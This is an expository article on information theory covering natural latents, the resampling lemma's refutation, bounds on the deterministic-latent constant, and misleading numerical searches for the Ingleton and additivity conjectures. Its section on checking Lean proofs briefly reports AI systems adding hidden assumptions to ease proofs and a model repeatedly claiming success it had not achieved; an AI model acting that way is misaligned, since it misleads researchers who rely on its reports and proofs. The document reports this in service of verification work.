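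This gives a redundancy error from X₂ of almost exactly rb ln 2, and a new error after resampling of almost exactly (rb/2)(ln(1/(4rb)) + 1). The last row of the next table shows the results, in nats. The other rows use the same family with much less extreme values, r = 30 and c = b/10:

| b | Error from X₂ | Error from X₁ | New error | Ratio to larger old error | Ratio to sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
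| 10⁻⁴ | 1.79 × 10⁻³ | 4.76 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.21 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.91 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.63 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.61 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 1.386 × 10⁻⁸³ | 1.894 × 10⁻⁸⁸ | 1.900 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 137 | 137 |

The middle row alone refutes the lemma, and it needs no special software. Rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ hardly affect quantities near 10⁻⁸.

The first row suggests why the original search looked reassuring. At errors large enough to see on a plot, the ratio to the sum is about 4 for this family, the value Wentworth and Lorell's optimiser found. With r = 30, the ratio to the larger error passes 9 only when b falls below about a millionth, and it levels off near 15.5 as b shrinks further. A search that never reaches such small probabilities cannot find these counterexamples, however many starting points it uses.

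If b shrinks towards 0 while r stays fixed and c = b/10, the ratio to the sum approaches 5(r + 1)/11, so a large enough r makes the ratio exceed any constant. The ratio converges very slowly. For r = 20,000,000 the limit is about 9.1 million, but the ratio is only 137 at b = 10⁻⁹⁰, and b would have to fall to about 10 to the power of minus 5.5 million for the ratio to reach half the limit.

In the middle row, the problem comes from the case X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0. There Λ is almost always 0, but someone who sees only X₂ = 0 considers both values about equally likely. Someone who sees only X₁ = 1 is almost certain that Λ is 0 and would be badly surprised by Λ = 1, but that surprise occurs together with X₂ = 0 only once in a billion times, so the average penalty is small. After resampling, Λ′ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whenever X₂ = 0. This makes the surprising combination about 15 times as common,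 while the penalty for each occurrence is still nearly 17 nats.

In this family Λ is far from being a natural latent, because its mediation error is about 0.48 nats. The family still refutes the lemma, which assumes nothing about mediation, but not the theorem about deterministic latents, which assumes that the mediation error is small. Harwood and Gillen had another example for the theorem, in which the new error was more than 9.77 times the largest of the three old errors, and 3.39 times their sum. So the constant of 9 fails even when the mediation error is assumed to be small, and the earlier numerical estimate of about 1 for the sum was also wrong.

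Gillen found that sympy, the high-precision software, sometimes dropped precision without warning, which had caused significant errors in a few of his KL divergences. He and Harwood later switched to Mathematica. Asking a program for 100 digits does not ensure that all 100 are correct. Interval arithmetic is safer in this respect, because a loss of precision shows up as a wider range.

### The mistake in the second step

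The expansion in the second step is accurate only when Q/P is near 1. But the first step makes the errors small by multiplying the probabilities of the original values by p under both distributions, which leaves Q/P unchanged at those values.

Suppose that a rare event has probability z under P and 0.01z under Q, and that a second outcome accounts for the rest. For small z, the divergence D(P‖Q) is about z ln 100 − 0.99z, or 3.62z, and the sum of squared differences of root probabilities is about (1 − 0.1)²z, or 0.81z. The ratio of the divergence to the sum is about 4.5, whereas the expansion predicts 2, and it stays near 4.5 as z shrinks. If the two probabilities differ by a factor of a million, the ratio is 12.8. The ratio grows with the logarithm of that factor, so no constant can replace the 2.

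Gillen and Harwood traced the failure to the third-order term of the expansion, which contains the cube of (√P − √Q)/√P. This ratio stays constant as z shrinks. Wentworth at first doubted that this was fatal, because the formula multiplies the cube by P, and the product goes to 0. But the product shrinks only as fast as the second-order term, so it never becomes negligible by comparison. Wentworth and Lorell accepted the objection after a closer look.

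Gillen came close to finding the problem when the lemma first appeared. He commented that the first step "feels like magic" and that he was suspicious of it, although everything else made sense to him. The first step is correct, but the errors it makes small are not small in the sense that the second step needs. The third step is also correct, so the lemma holds with a constant of 9 if Σ(√P − √Q)² replaces the KL divergence throughout.

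### The chainability conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell soon estimated a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. Their first idea was to change the error measure so that it averaged out the latent and counted only wrong predictions about the observables. Harwood and Gillen pointed out that this makes the redundancy conditions trivial, and Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this form of the measure did not work for those conditions.

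Next they looked for a weaker statement that might support a new proof. They considered changing a distribution P to satisfy one of the natural latent conditions exactly, then changing the result to satisfy another exactly. The chainability conjecture states that the KL divergence of the final distribution from P is at most a constant times the sum of the two conditions' errors under P. A quick numerical test on one redundancy condition followed by mediation found no violation, even with a constant of 1.

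They hoped the conjecture held for any sequence of independence conditions of this kind, but Lorell found numerical counterexamples to that general version. The cases they needed for natural latents still seemed to hold, and after some discussion with a language model they proved the case with two redundancy conditions, with a constant of 1.

The proof is short. Let Q be the distribution that keeps P's observables but predicts Λ from X₁ alone, and let S be the one that predicts Λ from X₂ alone. The errors of the two redundancy conditions are D(P‖Q) and D(P‖S). Let R be the result of applying both changes, first the one for X₁ and then the one for X₂. Because S and R both predict Λ from X₂ alone, and S does so with the true conditional probabilities,

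D(P‖R) = D(P‖S) + D(S‖R).

Averaging the predictions of P and Q over X₁ for each value of X₂ also gives S and R, respectively. This averaging cannot increase a KL divergence, so D(S‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q). Therefore D(P‖R) ≤ D(P‖Q) + D(P‖S).

This does not contradict the counterexample, because the two statements average over different distributions. In the middle row of the table, predicting Λ′ from X₁ gives an average error of 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ nats under the original distribution P, which is within the chainability bound of 3.5 × 10⁻⁸. Under the resampled distribution, the same predictions have an average error of 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ nats. The resampling lemma requires the second average, and a small error under P only weakly constrains the error on outcomes that are rare under P and common after resampling.

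### A version that holds for another divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this weakness by treating the two distributions alike. For distributions U and V with average M = (U + V)/2, it is

JS(U,V) = ½D(U‖M) + ½D(V‖M).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the information that one sample gives about which of two equally likely distributions, U or V, it came from. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, and the divergence always lies between about 0.35 and 0.5 times Σ(√U − √V)², even when U and V give an event probabilities that differ by a factor of a million. The geometric argument in the third step therefore works for it.

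*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proved the repaired lemma on October 31, 2025, about two weeks after the refutation. Let α be the redundancy error from X₂ before resampling, β the redundancy error from X₁ and μ the mediation error, all measured with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Resampling from X₂ reduces the redundancy error from X₂ to 0. The redundancy error from X₁ is then at most (2√α + √β)², and the mediation error is at most (2√α + √μ)². If all three errors equal ε before resampling, both bounds are 9ε, which has the same constant as the original lemma. For the distribution with b = 10⁻⁹, the larger redundancy error rises from 5.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.17 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of 2.3 instead of 13.6.

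Lorell tested the bounds on three binary variables, using random sampling and a gradient search for violations, and found none. A commenter ran another search, written by a language model, and also found none. These tests add little to the proof, since an optimiser had also failed to find a violation of the KL version, which is false.

Lorell left open whether the new divergence is the right measure of error. One commenter argued for keeping KL divergence because it measures how much worse an agent predicts and compresses its observations when it uses the wrong distribution. The original theorem, stated in KL divergence, had no valid proof until August 2026, when Lorell proved it a different way, with a constant of 1,771.

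## The constant in the natural latents theorem: what the optimisers found and what they missed

Lorell's theorem of August 2026 shows that a constant of 1,771 is large enough, but the best constant could be far smaller. Optimisers had suggested a value of about 1.8, but a Lean proof has since shown that the best constant is at least 1.948.

### The price of forbidding randomness

Adding up the three errors of a latent Λ gives it a single score, measured here in bits:

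score(Λ) = I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + I(X₁;Λ|X₂) + I(X₂;Λ|X₁).

If Λ is a function of X₁ and X₂, then H(Λ|X₁,X₂) = 0, so the last two terms of the score equal H(Λ|X₂) and H(Λ|X₁). These are the redundancy errors of a deterministic natural latent, so the same score works for both stochastic and deterministic latents.

For a given distribution of X₁ and X₂, let S be the lowest score of any latent and D the lowest score of any function of the two observables. The constant C is the smallest number for which D ≤ C·S holds for every distribution. It is the largest ratio D/S, or the limit that the largest ratios approach if no distribution attains it. Since functions are also latents, D is never below S, so C is at least 1. If S is 0, the exact version of the theorem implies that D is 0 too.

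Harwood and Gillen point out that three simple functions are always available. A constant scores I(X₁;X₂), because it satisfies both redundancy conditions exactly but explains none of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. A copy of X₁ scores H(X₁|X₂), and a copy of X₂ scores H(X₂|X₁). D is therefore at most the smallest of these three numbers. If X₁ is binary, I(X₁;X₂) and H(X₁|X₂) add up to H(X₁), which is at most 1 bit, so the smaller of the two, and therefore D, is at most half a bit.

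### Two fair coins

Harwood and Gillen studied in detail one family of distributions, in which X₁ and X₂ are fair coins that disagree with probability q. The constant scores 1 − h(q) and each copy scores h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The two scores cross at half a bit, when q ≈ 0.110.

A short argument shows that no other function does better. If the four outcomes are arranged in a circle in the order 00, 01, 11, 10, neighbours share the value of one coin. Each pair of neighbours on which a function takes different values adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors. A function that is not constant must change at least twice around the circle, so its score is at least h(q). D is therefore the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q).

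The best stochastic latent that Harwood and Gillen found is also binary. It equals 0 with probability t if both coins are 0, and with probability 1 − t if both are 1. If the coins disagree, it is a fair coin flip. With m = (1 − q)t + q/2, its score is

4h(m) − 3(1 − q)h(t) − 3q − h(q).

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives m/(1 − m) = (t/(1 − t))^(3/4). Raising both sides to the fourth power turns this into a polynomial equation of degree 7. One root is t = 1/2, which makes the latent pure noise, and dividing it out leaves a polynomial of degree 6. Harwood and Gillen used Mathematica to find the root that minimises the score. They then found numerically that D/S peaks at 1.81792.

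Rounded parameters come close to this value. With q = 0.11 and t = 0.95, the mediation error is 0.0700 bits and each redundancy error is 0.1025 bits, so the total score is 0.2750. The best function scores 0.4999, so the ratio is 1.8176. When the coins disagree at least a quarter of the time, the formula is lowest at t = 1/2, so randomness gives no advantage within this family of latents.

Harwood and Gillen showed that their latent is a local minimum by checking second derivatives. They believed it was also the global minimum but had not proved it. The lower bound on C holds without that proof, since a better stochastic latent would reduce S and raise the ratio. But it remains open whether 1.81792 is the highest ratio for two fair coins.

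### A larger search with a smaller answer

Gillen had reported in October 2025 that D was within a factor of 2 of S in every case he had tried. For the January 2026 results, he and Harwood also searched over uneven binary variables and pairs of three-valued variables. The three-valued search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the ratios of D to S found so far and uses it to choose the next distribution. For each distribution, an inner search looked for the best stochastic and deterministic latents. After tens of hours of searching, the largest ratios for three-valued variables clustered around 1.79, apart from a few higher ones that turned out to be errors.

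That figure should have been at least 1.818. A binary variable is also a three-valued variable whose third value has probability zero, so the larger problem includes every case from the smaller one and its true maximum can't be lower. The search had therefore missed a ratio that Harwood and Gillen already knew.

The search fell less than 2% short of the known ratio. Because it missed a ratio that exists, its failure to find one of 1.9 or 2.5 was weak evidence that none existed. Harwood and Gillen did warn that their optimiser often became stuck in local optima and that the problem grew quickly with the number of values.

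They considered the results moderately strong evidence for the conjecture itself, which requires only that C be finite. They also relied on the exact case and on the conjecture's apparent truth for the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Their conclusion was right. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two, and settling it took seven months.

Small variables can also mislead someone looking for a proof. Harwood and Gillen hoped to show that S is always at least a fixed fraction of the smallest of I(X₁;X₂), H(X₁|X₂) and H(X₂|X₁). That would prove the conjecture, because one of the three simple functions would always be good enough. A reader found a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are strings of 2k random bits that agree on their first k bits and are otherwise independent. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, so S and D are both 0, but each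 of the three quantities equals k bits. With k = 1, this example needs only four values per variable. No such example exists for the two fair coins, because one of the simple functions is always optimal for them.

Harwood and Gillen also tried treating stochastic latents as random mixtures of deterministic ones. The redundancy error of a mixture is at most the average of the errors of its parts, but proving the conjecture requires a bound in the other direction, showing that mixing cannot reduce the error too much. The reverse inequalities they tried gave a ratio with no upper bound.

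### How an inner search can distort the ratio

The computation is a nested optimisation in which an outer search maximises D/S over distributions and two inner searches minimise S and D for each distribution. Either inner search can stop too early and overestimate its minimum, which lowers the ratio if the error is in S and raises it if the error is in D.

If the search for a stochastic latent stops too early, the reported S is too high and the ratio is too low. For example, a gradient method that starts with a coin flip unrelated to the observables as its latent does not move, because all the first derivatives of the score are zero there. For the fair coins with q = 0.11, it would report an S of 0.5001 and a ratio of about 1, although the true ratio is about 1.8.

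If the search for a function stops too early, D is too high, and so is the ratio. The outer search looks for the largest reported ratio, so it tends to settle on distributions for which the search for a function went badly. The highest ratios in a long run are therefore the ones most in need of checking. Harwood and Gillen traced their few ratios well above 1.79 to bad local minima in the inner loop.

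A proposed counterexample from the discussion of the bounty problem shows how large this error can be. A reader constructed two observables from three random bits and compared latents by their largest single error instead of the sum of their errors. The seven latents the reader tried each had an error more than five times that of a given stochastic latent. The two observables are fair coins that disagree with probability 0.1008. The reader then tried a function that records only whether both coins are 1, and the ratio fell to about 2.6. By the circle argument, every function other than a constant has a redundancy error of at least h(q)/2, so no function has a lower ratio.

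The reader also reported finding other distributions with ratios above 5 by hill-climbing. But that search's candidates included at most six of the fifteen possible functions of two coins. These ratios can't refute the conjecture, because one of the missing functions may have a much lower error.

### What a rigorous lower bound needs

The two kinds of error suggest a simple way to prove a lower bound on C. A researcher needs one explicit distribution, one explicit stochastic latent and the score of every function. The stochastic latent doesn't have to be optimal, because any stochastic latent's score is an upper bound on S.

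That check is finite. The score of a function depends only on which outcomes it groups together, so two functions with the same groups are equivalent. Four outcomes can be grouped in 15 ways. For the coins with q = 0.11, the scores are:

| Groups | Number of functions | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of one coin | 2 | 0.4999 |
| Constant | 1 | 0.5001 |
| One matching outcome, and the other three together | 2 | 0.5087 |
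| Two neighbours together, and the other two each alone | 4 | 0.7499 |
| All four outcomes separate | 1 | 0.9998 |
| The two mismatches together, and each match alone | 1 | 1.1098 |
| One mismatch, and the other three together | 2 | 1.1926 |
| The two matches together, and each mismatch alone | 1 | 1.8898 |
| The two matches together, and the two mismatches together | 1 | 1.9998 |

The lowest of the fifteen scores is 0.4999 and the explicit stochastic latent scores 0.2750, so C is at least 1.817. The second and third rows are close to the first, so a local search over functions could easily return one of them instead. That would cause only a small error, but missing all three rows would raise the ratio of the two scores to 2.7.

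Two three-valued variables have nine joint outcomes, which can be grouped in 21,147 ways. A program can score every grouping for each distribution. Doing so would have removed one of the two inner searches and the false counterexamples that come with it. The method becomes impractical for larger variables. Two four-valued variables have 16 joint outcomes and about 10.5 billion groupings, and two five-valued variables have more than 4 × 10¹⁸. A proof for larger cases needs an argument that rules out many functions at once, as the circle does for the coins.

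The scores contain logarithms, so a formal proof also needs interval arithmetic to bound the stochastic latent's score from above and each function's score from below. Radisic (2026) announced a Lean tool that proves such bounds on logarithms and other standard functions. It can also search for a tight constant by branch-and-bound and then generate the formal proof. Rounding is a minor concern in the coin example, because all the probabilities are moderate and a proof that C exceeds 1.8 needs only about three correct digits.

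### From 1,771 to 96, and from 1.838 to 1.948

Lorell published the theorem on August 11, 2026, after about a month of experiments in which language models translated mathematics into Lean and wrote proofs in it. The theorem covers observables with any finite number of values. For every distribution, some function has a score at most 1,771 times that of any latent. Lorell described the proof as unfit for human readers and did not write it out in ordinary mathematical prose.

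The figure is not directly comparable with the 9 in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which was meant to limit each error separately. If each of the three errors of a stochastic latent is at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, and the new theorem gives a function whose errors add up to at most 5,313ε.

Lorell expected the true constant to be much smaller, somewhere between 2 and 5. The numerical work suggested about 1.838, a figure that recurred in different tests and was close to the value Harwood and Gillen had found. Another contributor doubted that 1.838 was right and then proved in Lean that C is at least 1.948.

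The numerical searches had therefore agreed on a value that was too low. Searches that use similar methods on similar small distributions can all miss the same case that gives a higher value. The evidence that C was finite was more reliable because it did not depend on finding the exact worst case.

Contributors also reduced the upper bound. One of them used Anthropic's Claude Fable to bring it down to 698, and later work brought it down to 96. The proved results compare with the earlier estimates as follows:

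| Value | What it says about C | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1.818 | at least this | Explicit latent for two fair coins |
| 1.838 | about this, now refuted | Repeated numerical searches |
| 1.948 | at least this | Lean proof |
| 96 | at most this | Lean proof |
| 698 | at most this | Lean proof |
| 1,771 | at most this | Lean proof |

The upper bound of 96 is about 49 times the lower bound, and it is too large to be useful in many simple cases. In the earlier example of the foggy mirror and the goose pimples, the exact temperature has a score of 0.119 bits. The theorem guarantees a function with a score of at most 11.4 bits, but a function that copies the state of the mirror has a score of 0.140 bits. For any two binary observables, at least one of the simple functions has a score of at most half a bit. The theorem improves on that only when a stochastic latent has a score below 0.0052 bits,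 or below 0.00028 bits with the original constant of 1,771.

The size of the constant matters because of how Wentworth and Lorell planned to use the theorem. They consider stochastic natural latents relatively easy to find in data, because a researcher can search for three variables where each makes the other two nearly independent. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent, but if the constant is large, the guarantee is weak unless the independence is almost perfect. Lorell also wants a smaller constant for theoretical reasons. If the true value is about 2, a proof that gives 500 probably relies on steps that reveal little about why the theorem holds. A nearly tight proof would have to follow the structure of the worst case.

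### Checks on the formal statement

Because nobody had a readable proof, confidence in the result depended on Lean and on whether the formal statement matched the conjecture. Xena advises testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Another researcher's failed attempt to prove the same result gave particular reason for caution here. The researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable, which reported success with a similarly large constant. When asked for a formal version, the model found and repaired flaws dozens of times without finishing, and the researcher gave up.

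One reader asked two AI models to look for exploits in Lorell's code and to compare the theorem with the intended one, and neither model found a problem. Another reader objected that a model that reads AI-generated text may adopt the way of thinking of the model that wrote it, including a tendency to cheat. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent checkers.

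The most convincing check came from someone who had formalised the conjecture by hand before Lorell published the proof. They wrote a small amount of code to connect the two versions, which showed that Lorell's proof also proved their own statement. They also ran the result through Comparator, a tool designed to withstand deliberate attempts to deceive Lean's ordinary checking. A hidden extra assumption in Lorell's definitions would probably have made it impossible to connect the two versions. They had seen AI systems add such assumptions to make a proof easier.

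Claude Opus 5 later found a mismatch between the advertised constant and the main theorem. It rebuilt the code for the 698 bound from a clean copy, which took 8,734 build steps, and confirmed that the code had no unproved placeholders and used only Lean's three standard axioms. But the 698 bound was in a separate theorem about an internal quantity, and the two main theorems that other users would import still had the constant 1,771. Both statements were correct, but someone who imported the main theorem and cited it for 698 would have been citing the wrong theorem.

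A similar mismatch appeared when a contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to any number of observables. The contributor had checked the formal definitions and was satisfied with them, but later noticed that the proof covered only weak natural latents, which can be nearly determined from the observables when any one of them is left out. The contributor had meant to cover strong natural latents, which can be nearly determined from any single observable.

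The difference is large for Wentworth and Lorell's example of a biased die. Any 999 of 1,000 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias, while a single roll gives hardly any information about it. The contributor later added proofs for strong latents and for all the cases in between. The bounds depend on the number of observables, so combining observables into larger groups may help. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this for the die, where the first 500 rolls and the last 500 can serve as two observables.

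### A stronger version that fails

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors, so a function may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic latent if its redundancy errors are small enough. One contributor wanted to rule out this trade-off. In the stronger version, the function's mediation error must be no larger than the stochastic latent's, and the sum of its redundancy errors must be at most a constant times the sum of the latent's.

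Claude Opus 5 refuted this version with the two fair coins. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability λ, independently of how the coins land, and is otherwise blank. Its mediation error is (1 − λ)(1 − h(q)), because the coins have no mutual information left once X₁ is revealed but keep all of it, 1 − h(q), when the latent is blank. Its redundancy errors add up to λh(q).

A constant function has a mediation error of 1 − h(q), which is slightly too large for any λ above 0. By the circle argument, every other function has redundancy errors that add up to at least h(q). A copy of X₁ has redundancy errors that add up to exactly h(q), and it has no mediation error. The ratio of the redundancy errors is therefore h(q)/(λh(q)) = 1/λ, which grows without bound as λ approaches 0.

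For example, with q = 0.11 and λ = 0.01, the stochastic latent has a mediation error of 0.4951 bits and redundancy errors totalling 0.0050 bits. If its mediation error is set as the limit, the constant function exceeds that limit by only 0.0050 bits. The next option is the copy, whose redundancy errors total 0.4999 bits, a hundred times those of the stochastic latent. The original theorem is unaffected because the sums of mediation and redundancy errors are almost equal, at 0.5001 bits for the stochastic latent and 0.4999 for the copy.

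The failure depends on the exact limit on the function's mediation error. If the function may exceed the latent's mediation error by a fixed amount η, the constant function meets the limit once λ is small enough, and the ratio in this example cannot exceed (1 − h(q))/η. For η = 0.01 and q = 0.11, that is about 50. If the function may have up to twice the latent's mediation error, the ratio cannot exceed 2. The counterexample therefore does not rule out a version of the theorem that allows a constant factor on both kinds of error.

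Another possible strengthening gives the mediation error a weight w in the score. Lorell's theorem is the case w = 1. It implies a bound for any fixed weight, with a constant of at most C times the larger of w and 1/w, because changing the weight changes the relative size of the errors by at most that factor. This constant grows without limit as w grows or approaches zero, so the theorem does not settle whether a single constant would work for all weights.

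## Two conjectures in information theory that numerical search wrongly supported

Several searches for the natural latents constant agreed on a value that was too low. Numerical searches had already given misleading support to two conjectures in information theory, one about the entropies of four random variables and the other about noisy quantum channels. Tests on small systems found no counterexample to either conjecture, but both were false.

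### The Ingleton inequality

The Ingleton inequality for four random variables is

I(A;B) ≤ I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D).

It always holds if the four variables are linear combinations of the same independent, uniformly random symbols, as they are in linear codes for communication networks. Other variables can violate it. Let C and D be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, let A be 1 if both coins are 1, and let B be 1 if at least one of them is. If C is 0, A must be 0, and if C is 1, B must be 1. Knowing C therefore always fixes either A or B, so I(A;B|C) is 0. By symmetry, I(A;B|D) is also 0, and I(C;D) is 0 because the coins are independent. But I(A;B) is 0.123 bits, so the inequality fails.

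In *Non-Shannon Information Inequalities in Four Random Variables*, Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger (2011) measured the size of a violation with the Ingleton score. This is the right side of the inequality minus the left side, divided by the total entropy H(A,B,C,D).

A negative score means the inequality fails. The division is necessary because a thousand independent copies of the same variables would multiply the numerator by a thousand. The two coins have a score of −0.0613.

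The score falls if the coins tend to agree. If they agree 70.1% of the time, I(C;D) rises to 0.120 bits, but I(A;B) rises to 0.288 bits. The total entropy is 1.880 bits, which gives a score of −0.0894. This distribution has four possible outcomes, or atoms. Dougherty and colleagues conjectured that no distribution has a lower score, and called this the four-atom conjecture. László Csirmaz had proposed the same distribution as the extreme case in 1996, but with a wrong numerical value.

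The evidence came from hill-climbing, in which Dougherty and colleagues started from random distributions with 2 to 10 possible values per variable and used Newton's method to lower the score. The best runs always ended at the four-atom distribution, a relabelled version of it, or several independent copies of it. The researchers reported finding the four-atom distribution's score "over and over again", but never a lower one.

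### Entropy that only dilutes the score

Matúš and Csirmaz (2013), in *Entropy region and convolution*, refuted the conjecture with a distribution whose score is only −0.0783. Each of its variables has four values, and 40 combinations of values have positive probability. Its score falls below that of the four-atom distribution only after entropy that contributes nothing to the violation is removed.

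Most of this entropy is private information, the part of a variable that remains uncertain when the other three are known. Private information cancels out of the numerator of the score but increases the denominator. The term I(A;B|C,D) can also be subtracted from the denominator without changing the numerator. For the distribution with 40 outcomes, the numerator is −0.3135 bits throughout:

| Denominator | Bits | Score |
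|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 4.005 | −0.0783 |
| Total entropy without private information | 3.435 | −0.0913 |
| The same, also without I(A;B given C,D) | 3.392 | −0.0924 |

The subtraction is valid because Matúš and Csirmaz prove that the scores of actual distributions come arbitrarily close to the last value. Roughly, the first step takes many independent copies of the four variables and conditions on a short random summary of each one, which removes its private information. The resulting distributions have many more than 40 outcomes, but nobody needs to write one down to refute the conjecture, because scores that approach −0.0924 must eventually fall below −0.0894.

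Matúš and Csirmaz found the example while mapping which combinations of entropies four variables can have. They optimised over variables with up to 11 values and generated more than five million points. They removed the superfluous entropy before measuring each point, which was the important difference from the earlier search.

Boston and Nan (2020), in *Violations of the Ingleton Inequality and Revising the Four-Atom Conjecture*, optimised this limiting score directly. Its denominator is H(A,B,C) + H(A,B,D) + H(C,D) − 2H(A,B,C,D). Even with only two values per variable, they reached a score of −0.0910. Apart from relabelling, their distribution is close to the four-atom one. It puts 97.7% of the probability on four outcomes of the same kind and spreads the other 2.3% over the rest.

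This explains why the earlier search settled on four atoms. The four-atom distribution has no superfluous entropy, so its ordinary and limiting scores are both −0.0894. Boston and Nan's two-valued distribution has 0.375 bits of superfluous entropy, and its ordinary score is only −0.0745. A program that minimises the ordinary score would reject it, although its limiting score is better than −0.0894. The main problem was therefore the score being minimised, not the number of values per variable. Distributions that beat −0.0894 on the ordinary score probably need many outcomes, but two values per variable are enough for a program that minimises the limiting score.

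A later search supports the claim about the number of outcomes. In *Mapping the Region of Entropic Vectors with Support Enumeration & Information Geometry*, Liu and Walsh (2015) listed every essentially different set of up to seven outcomes for four variables and numerically optimised the probabilities on each. Of the 5,107,735 sets with seven outcomes, 60,996 can violate the Ingleton inequality. None gave an ordinary score below that of the four-atom distribution.

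The best known limiting score is −0.0925000777, which Boston and Nan found with four values per variable. They then tried eight values, which gives 4,096 joint outcomes. To make the problem manageable, they required the probabilities to have some symmetry and ran a separate search for each of 255 possible symmetries. Millions of runs found nothing better, but about 100 of the 255 cases led to the two-valued record of −0.0910, and the runs reached the four-valued record only very occasionally. Because the search rarely found even the best known solution, its failure to find a better one is weak evidence that none exists. Boston and Nan left open whether the record is optimal or the true optimum is "extremely elusive".

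### How low the score could still be

A lower limit on the score must hold for every distribution. The Shannon inequalities, the basic inequalities of information theory, state that entropies and conditional mutual informations are never negative. Alone, they prove only that the score is at least −1/4. They allow, for example, an entropy of 2 bits for each variable, 4 bits for C and D together, 3 bits for every other pair, and 4 bits for any three variables and for all four. These values give a score of exactly −1/4, but no distribution has these entropies, even approximately.

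Zhang and Yeung ruled them out in 1998 by adding auxiliary variables. In the simplest version, a new variable R is a copy of C given A and B. This means that R has the same joint distribution with A and B as C does, but is independent of C and D given A and B. Such a variable always exists, so the Shannon inequalities must also hold for all five variables. Combined with the equations that define R, they imply new inequalities for the original four. One of these is a weaker form of the Ingleton inequality, with the extra terms I(A;B|C), I(A;C|B) and I(B;C|A) on the right side.

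For the numbers above, the left side is 1 bit and every term on the right is 0.

A linear program whose unknowns are the entropies finds the lowest score that such conditions allow. Its dual multipliers form a certificate of that bound. More copies give stronger bounds, but each new variable doubles the number of combinations of variables. Dougherty and colleagues spent an estimated 50 to 100 years of processor time on a search with up to three copy steps and four new variables.

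| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Shannon inequalities alone | at least −1/4 = −0.2500 |
| Zhang and Yeung's inequality | at least −1/6 ≈ −0.1667 |
| Dougherty and colleagues | at least −3/19 ≈ −0.1579 |
| Chang, from published inequalities | at least −5/32 ≈ −0.1563 |
| Chang, with new copies | at least −19/124 ≈ −0.1532 |
| Best known score | −0.0925 |

The last two bounds date from October 2026. *Improved Bounds on the Ingleton Score of Four Random Variables* (Chang, 2026) first showed that two inequalities in a list from 2013 already imply −5/32. Researchers kept quoting −3/19 for years after that list appeared. For example, *How to Use Undiscovered Information Inequalities* (Gürpınar and Romashchenko, 2019) gave a shorter proof of −3/19, which it described as the best known bound. That proof keeps all the equations for the copied variables in the linear program instead of extracting a few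 inequalities first.

Chang uses the same approach with four copy steps and six new variables. The program has 4,047 unknown entropies, and its certificate combines 1,862 Shannon inequalities with 380 equations from the copies. All the weights are exact fractions, so a short script can check the proof without a numerical solver. Chang used AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to search for copy steps and write the checking code.

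The new bound closes only about 7% of the gap between −3/19 and the best known score, −0.0925. Chang also gives a set of entropies that satisfies every condition in the program and scores exactly −19/124, so this program cannot prove a stronger bound. Adding every copy construction from the three published lists does not improve the bound. But the program is a relaxation, and these entropies may not belong to any distribution, so the extreme score could be anywhere from −19/124 (about −0.153) to −0.0925.

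### The additivity conjecture

The second conjecture concerns quantum channels, which describe what noise does to a quantum system. The state of the system is a matrix whose eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to 1. The state's von Neumann entropy is the Shannon entropy of these eigenvalues, treated as probabilities. A pure state has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest 0, so its entropy is 0. A channel's minimum output entropy is the lowest entropy its output can have across all inputs.

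Suppose a sender uses two channels at once. With separate inputs, the entropies of the two outputs add up. The sender can also use an entangled input, a joint quantum state that no mixture of separately prepared states can reproduce. The additivity conjecture stated that entanglement never lowers the minimum output entropy, so the minimum for two channels together always equals the sum of their separate minima.

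The conjecture mattered for communication. Peter Shor had proved it equivalent to several other additivity conjectures. *On Hastings' counterexamples to the minimum output entropy additivity conjecture* (2009) explains that one of these would have given a formula for how much classical information a quantum channel can carry, based on a single use of the channel. Without additivity, the calculation has to consider inputs entangled across any number of uses.

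Numerical tests on small channels found no violation, but researchers did find counterexamples to related conjectures that replace von Neumann entropy with Rényi entropy. The Rényi entropy of order p is log(Σ λᵢᵖ)/(1 − p), where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues, and it approaches the von Neumann entropy as p approaches 1. According to *Counterexamples to the Tensorization Property of Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2026), Werner and Holevo found a counterexample for orders above 4.79, and other researchers later found counterexamples for all orders above 1 and for orders near 0.

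Werner and Holevo's channel acts on three-dimensional systems. Every pure input gives an output with eigenvalues 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so two separate pure inputs give four joint eigenvalues of 1/4. A maximally entangled input gives one eigenvalue of 1/3 and eight of 1/12. At order 5, the largest eigenvalue dominates the sum, and the entangled input has the lower entropy, 1.978 bits compared with 2. At order 1, the eight small eigenvalues matter much more, and the entangled input has the higher entropy, 2.918 bits, so this small counterexample gave no sign that the original conjecture would fail.

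### Hastings's random channels

Hastings disproved the conjecture in *Superadditivity of communication capacity using entangled inputs* (2008, published in a journal in 2009). The construction uses two channels. The first applies one of D randomly chosen unitary operations (the quantum equivalent of rotations) to its input, and the second uses the complex conjugates of the same operations.

A maximally entangled input has a special property. If both channels happen to pick matching operations, the two changes cancel and the state comes out as it went in. When all D operations are equally likely, this happens with probability 1/D. Each of the other D² − D pairs of operations has a probability of 1/D². The output is therefore a mixture with one unusually likely component, and its entropy is at most

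2 ln D − (ln D)/D.

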